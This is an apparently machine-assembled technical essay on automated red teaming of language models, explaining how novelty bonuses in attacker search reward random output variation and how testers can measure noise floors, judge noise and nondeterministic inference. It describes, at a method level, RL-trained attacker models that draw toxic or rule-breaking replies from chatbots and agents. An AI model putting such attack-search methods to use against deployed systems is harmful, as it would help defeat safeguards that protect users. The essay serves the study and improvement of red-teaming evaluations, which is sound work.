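# How novelty-seeking search fails when the system under test behaves randomly

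## Novelty-seeking search and the problem of random outcomes

Automated red teaming uses one program to find inputs that make another program misbehave. The program being tested, called the target, is usually a language model or an agent built on one, such as a chatbot that can look up flights and make bookings. A search program sends the target an input (a prompt), receives an output (a response) and keeps the cases that count as failures. Many search programs also earn a reward for finding something new, so that they don't keep returning the same failure. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. A search that rewards novelty can then reward this random variation as if it were a new finding.

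Suppose a tester runs such a search against an airline's chatbot. The search sends "Can I get a refund if I miss my flight?" and the chatbot wrongly promises a full refund. The search then replaces "a refund" with "my money back", and the chatbot offers a voucher. When the search adds a comma, the chatbot mentions a fee that does not exist, and for the next version it requests a medical certificate. Each response differs from the previous ones, so each earns the reward, and training steers the search toward more versions of the same question. The report lists every answer as a new behaviour, but a tester who sends the original wording twenty more times may well get all of them. The chatbot's one defect is that it has no stable answer about missed flights, and the changes in wording did not cause the different responses.

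Very little randomness is enough to make one prompt look like several findings. If a target has eight equally likely kinds of answer to a prompt, ten repeats will turn up about six of them on average. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes a benchmark, NoveltyBench, that uses this kind of count as its score. A model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0 (temperature controls how random the choice of words is), a classifier groups equivalent answers, and the number of groups is the novelty score. This is a sensible way to measure variety, but in a failure report it would turn one prompt into as many as ten findings.

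### The search loop and the reason for a novelty bonus

An adversarial search runs in a loop. It proposes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. The judge is a classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. The score becomes a reward that changes what the search proposes next, and the search stores the finding in an archive.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) sets out the core of this loop. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions from a model with no special training drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The chatbot sampled its words at random from the most likely candidates, and the method took one reply per question, so whether a question counted as a failure depended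 on a single random draw. Sampling noise is this variation between responses to the same prompt. It starts in the response and passes into the judge's score, the reward and the archive.

A search that maximises failures without rewarding novelty settles on a few prompts. To see why, let π(x) be the probability that the search proposes prompt x, and let R(x) be the judge's average score over the target's responses to x, which is how *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) defines the reward. The search maximises the sum of π(x)·R(x) over all prompts. This sum is largest when all the probability is on the one prompt with the highest R, and finding a second, different failure adds nothing to it.

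Experiments mostly support this. When Perez and colleagues trained their question writer with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), the share of offensive replies rose to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), removing the diversity term from the reward made the prompt generator produce a very narrow set of prompts, one of which was little more than "would you" repeated over and over.

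Tava (2026) measured this narrowing in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. An attacker model wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava calculated the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same request. After 12 rounds of training on success alone, that distance had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 of the untrained attacker's in all three runs, while the success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs the distance first rose, at one point to 1.66 times its starting value, so a tester who stopped those runs early would have seen no narrowing.

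Some evidence points the other way. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the trained attackers that succeeded more often also produced more diverse attacks, although the untrained model was still slightly more diverse than the best of them. Adding a diversity reward, a common remedy, helped some runs but made others collapse.

A novelty bonus rewards a search for reaching outcomes that differ from those it has already seen, on top of the reward for success. For example, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) rewarded an attacker for attacks unlike its own past attempts. Such bonuses fall into three families. A count-based bonus shrinks as the same outcome recurs. A prediction-error bonus equals a learned model's error in predicting the outcome. A similarity-based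 bonus grows with the distance between an outcome and earlier ones.

Real systems can come close to the airline example. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play a customer and catch a flight-booking agent breaking any of 20 company rules, with a count-based bonus that favoured rules the agent had seldom broken. When the agent kept reporting that no flights were available, the auditor sometimes asked for nearby variants of the trip and kept collecting the same omissions. Those omissions were genuine, and the reward gave no credit for a third repeat of the same rule within a conversation. A pipeline that sorted findings by the wording of the response would have lacked this safeguard against rewarding repeats.

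### A coin and an unread book

The difficulty comes from two kinds of uncertainty that look alike at first. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much data is collected. Even after ten thousand tosses of a fair coin, nobody can predict how the next one will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information that more data can supply, such as not knowing what is on page fifty of a book before reading it.

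A search should explore outcomes it can learn to predict, such as the text of a book, and ignore random ones, such as coin flips. Both are unexpected at first, so a bonus based only on surprise cannot distinguish them.

Testing a target involves both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as does flipping a coin of unknown bias. Uncertainty about the target's next response to a prompt is aleatoric, while uncertainty about how often it fails on that prompt is epistemic. The tester wants to learn this failure rate, so twenty responses to one prompt may be useful for estimating it even when they have no value as separate discoveries.

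### From surprise to the noisy television

Researchers met this problem long before language models. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding a controller, a program that acts on its surroundings, whenever its model of the world made a wrong prediction. As the model learned, the reward from familiar situations would fade and the controller would move on, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

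A second paper of the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), identified the flaw. In partly random surroundings, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, because the model keeps making errors there and the errors keep bringing reward. Schmidhuber instead rewarded improvement in the model's predictions, so a coin toss brings no reward once the model has learned all it can about it. In a test world of 100 states, where some reactions were random, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. The comparison did not include the original surprise reward, so the experiment does not show how much the flaw had slowed learning.

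By 2018 the noisy-TV problem was a familiar thought experiment: an agent rewarded for prediction error comes upon a screen of static and stays there. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) had not seen this effect when they trained curious agents on dozens of video games for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, so they set up a test for it. They took a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last, added a television, and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although with long enough training some agents eventually reached the goal reliably. They also explained why a better model would not solve the problem. Even if the model is perfect, the expected bonus for a random event equals its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is, so the agent seeks out the most random events. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*,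 Burda, Edwards and colleagues list a coin flip as an equally good attractor.

The remote control in that maze matters because it lets the agent trigger the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) separates such action-triggered noise from state noise, which is present whatever the agent does. The paper's maze had a version of each. In the state-noise version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels at every step. In the action-triggered version, choosing to stand idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph.

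Some defences work against noise the agent can't control but fail against noise its actions trigger. One well-known method computes prediction error only on features of the world that the agent's actions can affect, so it ignores a screen of static that nobody controls. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes how the static passes through this filter once the agent holds the remote, because the agent's own actions then cause it. The paper also reports that action-triggered noise trapped a method reputed to be immune. In Hou and colleagues' maze, action-triggered noise hurt the existing methods most.

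A tester's search program chooses every prompt, so it can return to the most erratic one as often as its budget allows, and any bonus for varied responses will train it to do so. All the evidence in this line of research comes from mazes, video games and similar small worlds, and extending it to attacks on language models is an inference. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that raising the temperature or drawing more samples only varies the output of a fixed model. Curiosity in Schmidhuber's sense needs a component that predicts how the environment will react and improves with each observation. An attacker without one cannot detect when a prompt has stopped being informative, which suggests that many language-model attackers are badly equipped to handle random responses.

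### Where the analogy breaks down

A robot in a maze cannot return to an earlier moment to see whether an unexpected event would happen again, so it has to infer which events were random from a stream of unrepeated ones. A tester can send the same prompt fifty times, each in a fresh conversation, and measure the sampling noise directly from the spread of the responses. The agents of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, by contrast, had to train a neural network to estimate the randomness in their environments.

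Testers can often reduce the randomness, too. Tava ran the target at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, and fixed the software version because outputs can vary even between repeated runs. The attacker stayed at temperature 1.0, so nearly all the variety came from the attacker. This design works well for studying an attacker, but it is a weaker test of a product that runs at a higher temperature, because a failure that occurs in one out of fifty responses may never appear at temperature 0.

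Unlike television static, which teaches the robot nothing, random variation in a chatbot's responses can include failures that a tester needs to find. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of its responses to a common question, about two hundred of every ten thousand people who ask it will receive that advice. A tester who filtered out every prompt with variable responses would miss this failure.

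Unlike the robot, the tester relies on a judge that can be wrong. On the four rules in Mishra and colleagues' study that required a judgment of meaning, the judge model agreed with human annotators in only 39.6% of cases. During training, the failures it flagged on one of those rules rose from 133 to 302, and a deterministic check confirmed none of them. Repeating the tests would not fix this, because the error comes from the judge rather than from sampling noise, and the same judge could make the same mistake on fresh responses. Perez and colleagues had already advised using an inaccurate classifier only to nominate candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

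### The decisions, in order

A tester who builds a novelty-seeking search has six decisions to take. The order matters, because each one relies on those above it.

1. How random is the target? The tester repeats a sample of prompts with nothing changed and records the novelty score that repetition alone produces. This score is the noise floor.
2. What should novelty be measured on? *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) compares prompts with earlier prompts, which keeps the target's noise out of the bonus but can reward a rewording that changes nothing. Responses and kinds of failure are the alternatives.
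3. Which family of bonus suits that choice, and does it need a correction for noise? Text-based measures carry an extra risk, since, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes of some of them, a model can raise its novelty score by producing incoherent text.
4. What does a finding need before it enters the archive, and what may replace it there, when a single lucky response can make a weak prompt look strong?
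5. How many fresh responses, none of them used to select the finding, will establish how often the failure occurs?
6. How will the report compare its diversity figure with the noise floor, and will the whole pipeline give the right answer on a control target, a stand-in whose randomness or number of failures the tester knows in advance?

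## Measuring how random the target is

Measuring the noise floor needs no search program, only a sample of prompts that the tester sends repeatedly without changing a character.

### The repeat test

Forty prompts with ten repeats each would be a reasonable start. They require 400 responses and give 45 pairs of responses to compare for each prompt. Ten repeats show the ordinary spread, but they would miss a failure with a 2% rate about four times in five, so rare failures need a separate, larger test. Each repeat is run in a fresh conversation with the same settings, standing instructions and tools as the planned search. Shuffling the order and spreading the repeats over several days also helps. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats repeats of a safety prompt as independent trials, but warns that shared server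 conditions may correlate them. If they are correlated, the calculated margins of error would be too narrow.

The tester stores the text, its descriptor and the judge's verdict for each repeat, because the three can vary by very different amounts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent harmful requests to four small open models and had a judge label each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature 0, one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of prompts, but the label changed for only 9.2%. A bonus for any change in the text would have rewarded random variation on more than four-fifths of those prompts.

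The noise floor is the result of applying the search's own novelty calculation to repeated runs of the same prompt. For a similarity-based bonus, it is the average distance between two responses. For a search that sorts outcomes by descriptor, it is the number of different descriptors across ten repeats. For verdicts, it is the share that differ from the prompt's most common verdict.

An average over all prompts can mislead, because a few prompts cause most of the instability. About three-quarters of Larsen's prompts drew the same label every time. But Larsen classed 89.3% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material as unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 responses shared a label. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable. A search rewarded for varied outcomes will drift toward prompts like the copyright requests, where the average badly understates the noise. The sample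 should therefore include borderline requests and some prompts from a short trial run of the search, and the tester should look at the noisiest tenth of prompts as well as the average.

Without this baseline, the effect of rewording a prompt is hard to interpret. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), small changes to a prompt flipped the refusal decision more than 20% of the time for some kinds of text, such as ransomware notes. But Larsen's prompts changed label in 13% to 24% of cases when run five times at temperature 1.0 with no rewording. The models and prompts differ, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but a flip rate of 20% could be mostly noise. The same experiments never got the models to produce executable malware, a result we can interpret without the baseline.

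### Separating the sources of variation

Two runs of the same prompt can differ because of the random choice of words, small numerical differences in the computation, an agent's tools and environment, or the judge. To isolate one of these sources, the tester repeats that step and holds the others fixed.

| Source | What to hold still | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | One stored response | The judgement |
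| Numerical differences | Prompt and environment, with temperature at 0 | The response |
| Random choice of words | Prompt and environment, with temperature as in the product | The response, comparing its spread with the spread at temperature 0 |
| Tools and environment | A recorded list of the agent's actions | The actions, checking whether the tools reply differently |

The judge is the easiest to test, since it can judge a stored response again without rerunning the target. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two responses was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, and for 28% of the questions more than 20% did. The test was hard because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials. A preference for whichever response came first may therefore explain some of the flips.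 In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on a set of chatbot conversations, but it gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

Much of this noise comes from temperature, which the tester controls. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay-scoring judges at temperatures 0 and 0.7 and attributed between 38% and 100% of their run-to-run variance to the higher temperature, depending on the judge. Setting the judge to temperature 0, where the provider allows it, is an easy first step, although Yagubyan found some inconsistency even then.

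In Larsen's data, some prompts drew five identical responses at temperature 0, so any difference in their labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, but to 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes at that temperature therefore came from the judge alone. The same judge gave mixed labels nearly forty times as often for Qwen as for Llama, so judge noise measured on one target does not carry over to another.

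If the judge gives numerical scores, a tester can separate the judge's noise from the target's variation by collecting ten responses to the same prompt and having the judge score each one five times. The variance among the five scores for each response, averaged over the ten responses, estimates the judge's noise. Subtracting this from the variance of all fifty scores leaves the target's own variation.

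Repeating the measurement doesn't remove a judge's consistent mistakes, so a second judge is needed. Larsen's two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 responses. Most of those were plain refusals, which are easy to agree on, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.62. The Claude judge labelled 8% of the responses that the Llama judge called refusals as partial or full help. Of the prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B, 32% changed label at least once with the Llama judge and 27.3% with the Claude judge.

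### Why temperature 0 is not repeatable

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that identical prompts often produce different text even at temperature 0, where the output should be the same every time. In its experiment, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City".

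The randomness begins with rounding. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change because a server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up its sums. The rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely they can change which one comes first, and every later token then follows from a different text. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The lab rejects the common explanation that the processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order, because a model's ordinary computation gives exactly the same result when the same set of requests is run again. When the lab replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000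 responses were identical.

The effect can be much larger than a change from "Queens" to "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* varied the batch size and the number and type of processors for a small reasoning model at temperature 0. The model's accuracy changed by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. The longer the chain of reasoning, the more an early rounding difference can change the output.

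The tester can't run this test on some current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting, and some values return an error. Repeated runs on such a target show the combined effect of random word choice and numerical differences. That is enough to set a noise floor, since both will also affect the search.

### How much safety decisions and agents vary

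Larsen's main experiment ran 876 harmful prompts at 20 settings each, combining four temperatures with five random seeds (the starting numbers from which a computer generates its random choices). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once. This figure mixes the effects of chance and temperature, so results within a single temperature better measure how much repeated runs differ. Across the five seeds, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, and between 12.6% and 23.6% did at temperature 1.0.

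These rates count prompts whose label changed at least once, so they would rise with more repeats, and they don't measure the chance that any one response is wrong. They also depend on how finely the judge sorts responses. Across all four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label when the judge used three labels, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal. All four models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and the rates may be higher or lower for larger models.

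Recent measurements on larger models come mostly from agents and cover task success rather than safety failures. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems in each of twelve configurations, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation. Runs on the same problem typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions.

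The total changes little between runs because good luck on one problem offsets bad luck on another. Results on individual problems vary much more. One of the agents in that study solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports a similar gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on planning and scheduling tasks. Of 107 tasks, it solved 47 at least once in three identical runs and 14 in all three. A search that looks for unusual behaviour one prompt at a time is affected by this larger variation.

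An agent's environment adds noise, much of which a tester can remove. *ContractBench* (2026) replaced the real clock with a simulated one, fixed the random elements of the environment and ran the models at temperature 0. Repeated runs gave identical results in 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs. The rest varied because the agents chose different strategies when time or the number of allowed requests was short. An agent's results can still vary widely when the environment starts out the same. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) resets its business software to the same state before each run, yet one agent scored 0.000 on an expenses task in one run and 0.679 in another.

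Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, almost completely ruled out the scoring step as a source of variation. Their agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, and each of six pairings of an agent with a model ran 52 times. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the pairings' averages. When they retrained the finished programs they checked, the scores moved by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agent, the model and the hosted service. They could not separate those three because a provider can change its software, load and routing at any time.

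### How much of a score belongs to the prompt

A search compares prompts, so the tester needs to know how much of the difference between two scores comes from the prompts and how much from chance. The tester can estimate both with a variance decomposition. Suppose a judge rates the severity of each response from 0 to 4, and the tester has ten responses per prompt.

First, the tester calculates the variance of the ten scores for each prompt and averages these variances over all prompts. This average is the within-prompt mean square, and in this example it is 0.30. Next, the tester takes the mean score of each prompt, calculates the variance of those means and multiplies it by ten. This is the between-prompt mean square, here 0.80. If every prompt had the same true severity, the two figures would be about equal, because means of ten noisy scores still differ by luck. Only the excess reflects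 real differences between prompts:

between-prompt variance = (0.80 − 0.30) / 10 = 0.05

The total variance of a single score is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, and differences between prompts account for 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%, of it. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. If the tester scored one response to every prompt, then repeated the process with new responses, the two sets of scores would correlate at only about 0.14. A search that keeps the prompt with the best single score would therefore be selecting mostly on luck.

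Averaging responses divides the noise variance by the number of responses and does not change the signal variance. With ten responses, signal makes up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.03), or about 63%, of the variance in the mean. Reaching 80% would take 24 responses per prompt, and 90% would take 54.

The subtraction in the first step is easy to forget. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for agents, but its printed formula uses the variance of the means without the subtraction. In the example, that would give 0.08 instead of 0.05, and a single response would appear to carry 21% signal. The error has little effect on most of the paper's results, which use 64 repeats per question, but it is serious with ten.

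In their measurements on a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, the share ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, compared ways of setting up an agent for scientific tasks. Among serious attempts, differences between setups explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between reruns of the same setup explained the other 53.9%. They concluded that a comparison needs about five runs per setup, which would give about 81% signal by the formula above.

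A tester should not borrow any of these figures, because the share depends on which prompts are in the sample. In a mixture of harmless questions and blatant attacks, the true failure rates differ widely, so even a single response looks reliable. Late in a search, most candidates are slight variations on one another, and their true failure rates may be almost equal. The signal in a single response could then fall close to zero while the target's randomness stays the same. The decomposition should therefore use the kind of prompts the search will have to choose between.

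The best way to divide a fixed number of responses between prompts and repeats depends on what is being measured. Mustahsan and colleagues show that using more prompts with fewer repeats gives a smaller error when estimating the target's average failure rate. In their example of 400 responses, 100 prompts with four repeats each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 prompts with 40 repeats each. But to find out whether an individual prompt is unstable, testers have to repeat that prompt.

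### What fixed seeds and deterministic servers can do

A tester who runs the model on their own hardware can now switch off the randomness. LMSYS, the group behind the model-serving software SGLang, built on the Thinking Machines method and added a seed for each request, so that the same prompt and seed always give the same response, even above temperature 0. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests in which 50 trials gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

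Deterministic mode is slower. In the Thinking Machines demonstration, a job that took 26 seconds on the ordinary server took 55 seconds in deterministic mode, and 42 after some optimisation. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34%. At its release, the method did not work for mixture-of-experts models, which include many large models, or for models that split each calculation across more than two processors.

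Hosted models offer weaker guarantees. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a best effort and warns that changes to its servers can alter the output. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, says some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the server version match. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI's older interface marks the setting as deprecated and that the newer one lacks it.

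Even a seed that made the target fully reproducible would not solve the search's problem, because it would fix one arbitrary draw from the target's possible responses. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 30% of its responses to a question, however the customer words it, and a search tries 100 wordings with the same seed. Changing the wording shifts the next-token probabilities, and once one token differs, the same random numbers are applied to different text. The responses to two nearly identical prompts may start with the same words, but one can break the rule while the other doesn't, as if the draws were unrelated. If the outcomes are unrelated, about 30 of the 100 wordings will fail.

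The tester then replays those 30 with the original seed, and every one fails again. They look like 30 reproducible failures, each with its own trigger, while the other 70 wordings look safe. Running each wording with ten new seeds would show that all 100 fail about three times in ten, and that the wording makes no difference.

Temperature 0 has the same weakness, and it can also change the behaviour under test. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, an agent that solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1.0 solved 20.4% at temperature 0.

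Deterministic inference is still useful for replaying a failure exactly, or for checking whether a change to the pipeline altered anything else. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. To estimate how the target behaves, a tester would do better to use the extra third of computing time to generate more responses with different seeds.

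## Choosing what novelty is measured on

The tester can control how much of the target's randomness affects the novelty bonus by choosing what the bonus compares. Suppose the airline's chatbot gives a different answer each time a customer asks about a missed flight. A bonus that compares the question with earlier questions stays the same whatever the chatbot answers, but one that compares the answers changes each time.

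### Prompts, responses and mixtures of responses

A prompt-level bonus compares a new prompt with earlier prompts. A response-level bonus compares one response, or the label a judge gives it, with earlier ones. A distribution-level bonus needs several responses to the same prompt. It compares their distribution, measured by something like the failure rate or the share of each kind of answer, with the distributions from earlier prompts.

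In the airline example, replacing "a refund" with "my money back" changes the prompt only slightly, so a prompt-level bonus is small. A response-level bonus may be large, because one sampled response promised a refund and the other offered a voucher. A distribution-level bonus is almost zero once there are enough responses, because both wordings lead to the same mixture of refunds, vouchers and invented fees.

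| What the bonus compares | Exposure to the target's noise | Query cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | None in the bonus itself, but noise still affects which prompts count as successes | Nothing beyond the one response the judge needs | Rewordings that leave the target's behaviour unchanged still earn a bonus |
| One response | Full, since repeats of one prompt can keep earning a bonus | Nothing beyond the one response the judge needs | Different attacks that draw the same response look like repeats |
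| A summary of many responses | Shrinks as the number of responses grows | Ten times as many queries for ten responses per prompt | Failures too rare to appear in the sample, and different attacks that produce the same mixture |

The search can also calculate a prompt-level bonus before it queries the target, so it can drop near-duplicate prompts without sending them.

How much noise affects a response-level bonus depends on what the bonus measures in the response. Coarse labels, such as Larsen's safety labels or the company rules in Mishra and colleagues' study, pick up less noise than the full text, but they also merge failures that a tester may want to keep separate.

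A distribution-level bonus is still noisy, and the noise shrinks slowly as the number of responses grows. Suppose two prompts both fail 30% of the time. With ten responses to each, their measured failure rates will differ by 16 percentage points on average, and a bonus for that difference would reward chance. With 100 responses to each, the average difference is still about 5 points. The bonus therefore needs to be zero for differences below a threshold, which the tester can set from the repeat test described earlier.

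*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes the sampling half of this approach. It runs each attack against the target several times, each time with no chat history, and records the share of runs that succeed instead of a single yes-or-no result. It uses these success rates to improve the prompt that instructs the attack generator. The rates measure an attack's effectiveness rather than its novelty, and none of the red-teaming systems discussed below uses a mixture of responses to measure novelty.

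### Rewarding new prompts

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues designed the prompt-level bonus in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, which several later studies used as a baseline. An attacker model π receives a starting text z and writes a prompt x, and the target returns a response y. Training maximises the average of

R(y) − β·KL − λ₀·log π(x|z) + λ₁·B₁(x) + λ₂·B₂(x)

R(y) is a toxicity classifier's score for the response. KL measures how far the attacker has drifted from the original language model, and penalising it discourages gibberish. The logarithm term is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for keeping its choice of words random. The last two terms reward novelty by comparing the prompt with every prompt the attacker has written so far in training. B₁ falls as the prompt shares more short word sequences with those earlier prompts, and B₂ falls as its embedding,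 a list of numbers that represents its meaning, gets closer to theirs.

The response appears only in R, so sampling noise cannot affect either novelty term. The noise makes R vary between draws, but this variation averages out. If a prompt's responses have an average toxicity of 0.2, its average R is 0.2, however much the responses vary. Noise in a distance between responses does not average out, because a distance is never negative. Random differences between responses add to the bonus, so a prompt with erratic responses gets a larger bonus on average than one with stable responses.

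Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a model with 137 million parameters, as the attacker, and ran each method with three random seeds. In each run of the first task, the attacker wrote 100,000 prompts by adding a few words to the opening of a film review, and another GPT-2 model continued the text. In the second task, the attacker wrote 40,000 instructions for either GPT2-alpaca or Dolly-v2-7B.

On the film reviews, the curiosity-trained attacker drew about as many toxic responses as the other trained attackers, and its prompts varied more in both wording and meaning. On the instructions, it also drew more toxic responses. The team also raised the temperature of an attacker with no novelty reward from 0.7 to 2.0. This made its prompts more diverse, but still less diverse than those of the curiosity-trained attacker, which was rewarded for prompts that differed from those it had already tried.

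The curiosity-trained attacker found 196 prompts that led Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with safety training, to produce responses the classifier labeled toxic. Sixteen people who each tested the same model for five minutes found none.

A diversity bonus measured on prompts can reward changes that hardly matter. Beutel and colleagues trained three attackers with this kind of bonus against GPT-4 Turbo. The average distance between attacks rose to 0.08, from 0.02 for attackers with no diversity reward, but the attacks still looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". The average success rate was 0.69, with a spread of ±0.42, and three seeds leave a good deal of uncertainty in these results.

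### An attacker that kept asking one question

To compare their method with one that measures novelty on responses, Hong and colleagues trained a second attacker to maximise toxicity and the average distance between the embeddings of the target's responses. It tended to write similar prompts that drew varied responses. They explained that the bonus rewarded the attacker for finding prompts with varied responses, even if it had already tried those prompts many times. This is the closest published parallel to the noisy television in work on language models.

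Nine toxic exchanges with Dolly were published for each method. In seven of the response-level attacker's nine, the prompt was the same crude question about sex, and Dolly gave seven different answers. Six of those prompts were identical, so the differences between Dolly's answers to them must be sampling noise. A bonus for varied responses would have rewarded those differences.

But the attacker with no diversity reward also repeated the same question in seven of its nine examples. Dolly gave five different answers to that question, compared with seven for the other attacker. The repetition may come from maximising success, which ordinarily narrows the search, with the noise adding little or nothing. Nine chosen examples per method are not enough to tell.

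The experiment also kept the target's randomness constant, so it cannot isolate sampling noise as the cause. A direct test would train the same attacker twice, once against the target at its normal temperature and once against a deterministic copy. The copy would always give the same response to the same prompt, so repeating a prompt would add no variety. If noise keeps the attacker from moving on to new prompts, the attacker should repeat itself more against the normal target.

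The comparison was also a little unfair to the response-level method, because Hong and colleagues judged all the attackers by the diversity of their prompts, which that method did not reward. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Refusal-Aware Red Teaming* with an 8-billion-parameter attacker, and the response-level method again did worse on prompt diversity than their own method. They did not vary the target's randomness either.

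Hong and colleagues credit the comparison method, which they describe as using distances between responses, to Casper, Lin and colleagues. But the diversity term in that group's paper, *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, uses distances between the target's embeddings of the generated prompts. A model can embed a prompt without choosing any words at random, so sampling noise would not affect this term. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, a benchmark of red-teaming methods, also describe the method as using distances between responses, as do Chen and colleagues. The repeated question is therefore evidence about the version that Hong and colleagues describe, but not much evidence about the original.

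The original compared prompts only within the current batch, so an attacker could reuse prompts from earlier batches without penalty. Casper and colleagues trained two attackers this way against GPT-2-xl, and on average 31% of the responses were toxic, compared with under 1% without an attack. They published five successful prompts from each attacker. One attacker's all began with the word "man", and the other's were variations on what people tell men and women. The prompts differed enough to avoid total collapse, but each attacker seems to have settled on a single theme.

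### How noise returns through the success test

The final diversity score is still noisy when the novelty bonus is measured on the prompt. Hong and colleagues calculated diversity only over prompts whose response exceeded a toxicity threshold, and they used one response per prompt, so which prompts were included depended partly on chance.

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 very different prompts, and each has a 5% chance of drawing a toxic response. About 50 will succeed. If the tester sends all 1,000 again, about 50 will succeed, but only two or three of those will have succeeded the first time. Both sets of successful prompts will get a high diversity score because their wordings differ. Listing the first 50 as distinct weaknesses would count the same weakness 50 times, because the target occasionally produces toxic text whatever the prompt.

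Lucky responses can inflate other measures too. *Stable-GFlowNet* counts "unique attacks" by grouping the successful prompts among 1,024 attempts into clusters of similar meaning, so one lucky response can add a cluster. *RedRFT* recalculates every prompt's diversity at the end of training, because the original values go out of date as the collection of earlier prompts grows. But it reuses the toxicity scores recorded during training, each from a single response. Scoring fresh responses to the same prompts would remove many of the lucky successes, and a later section covers how many responses a tester needs.

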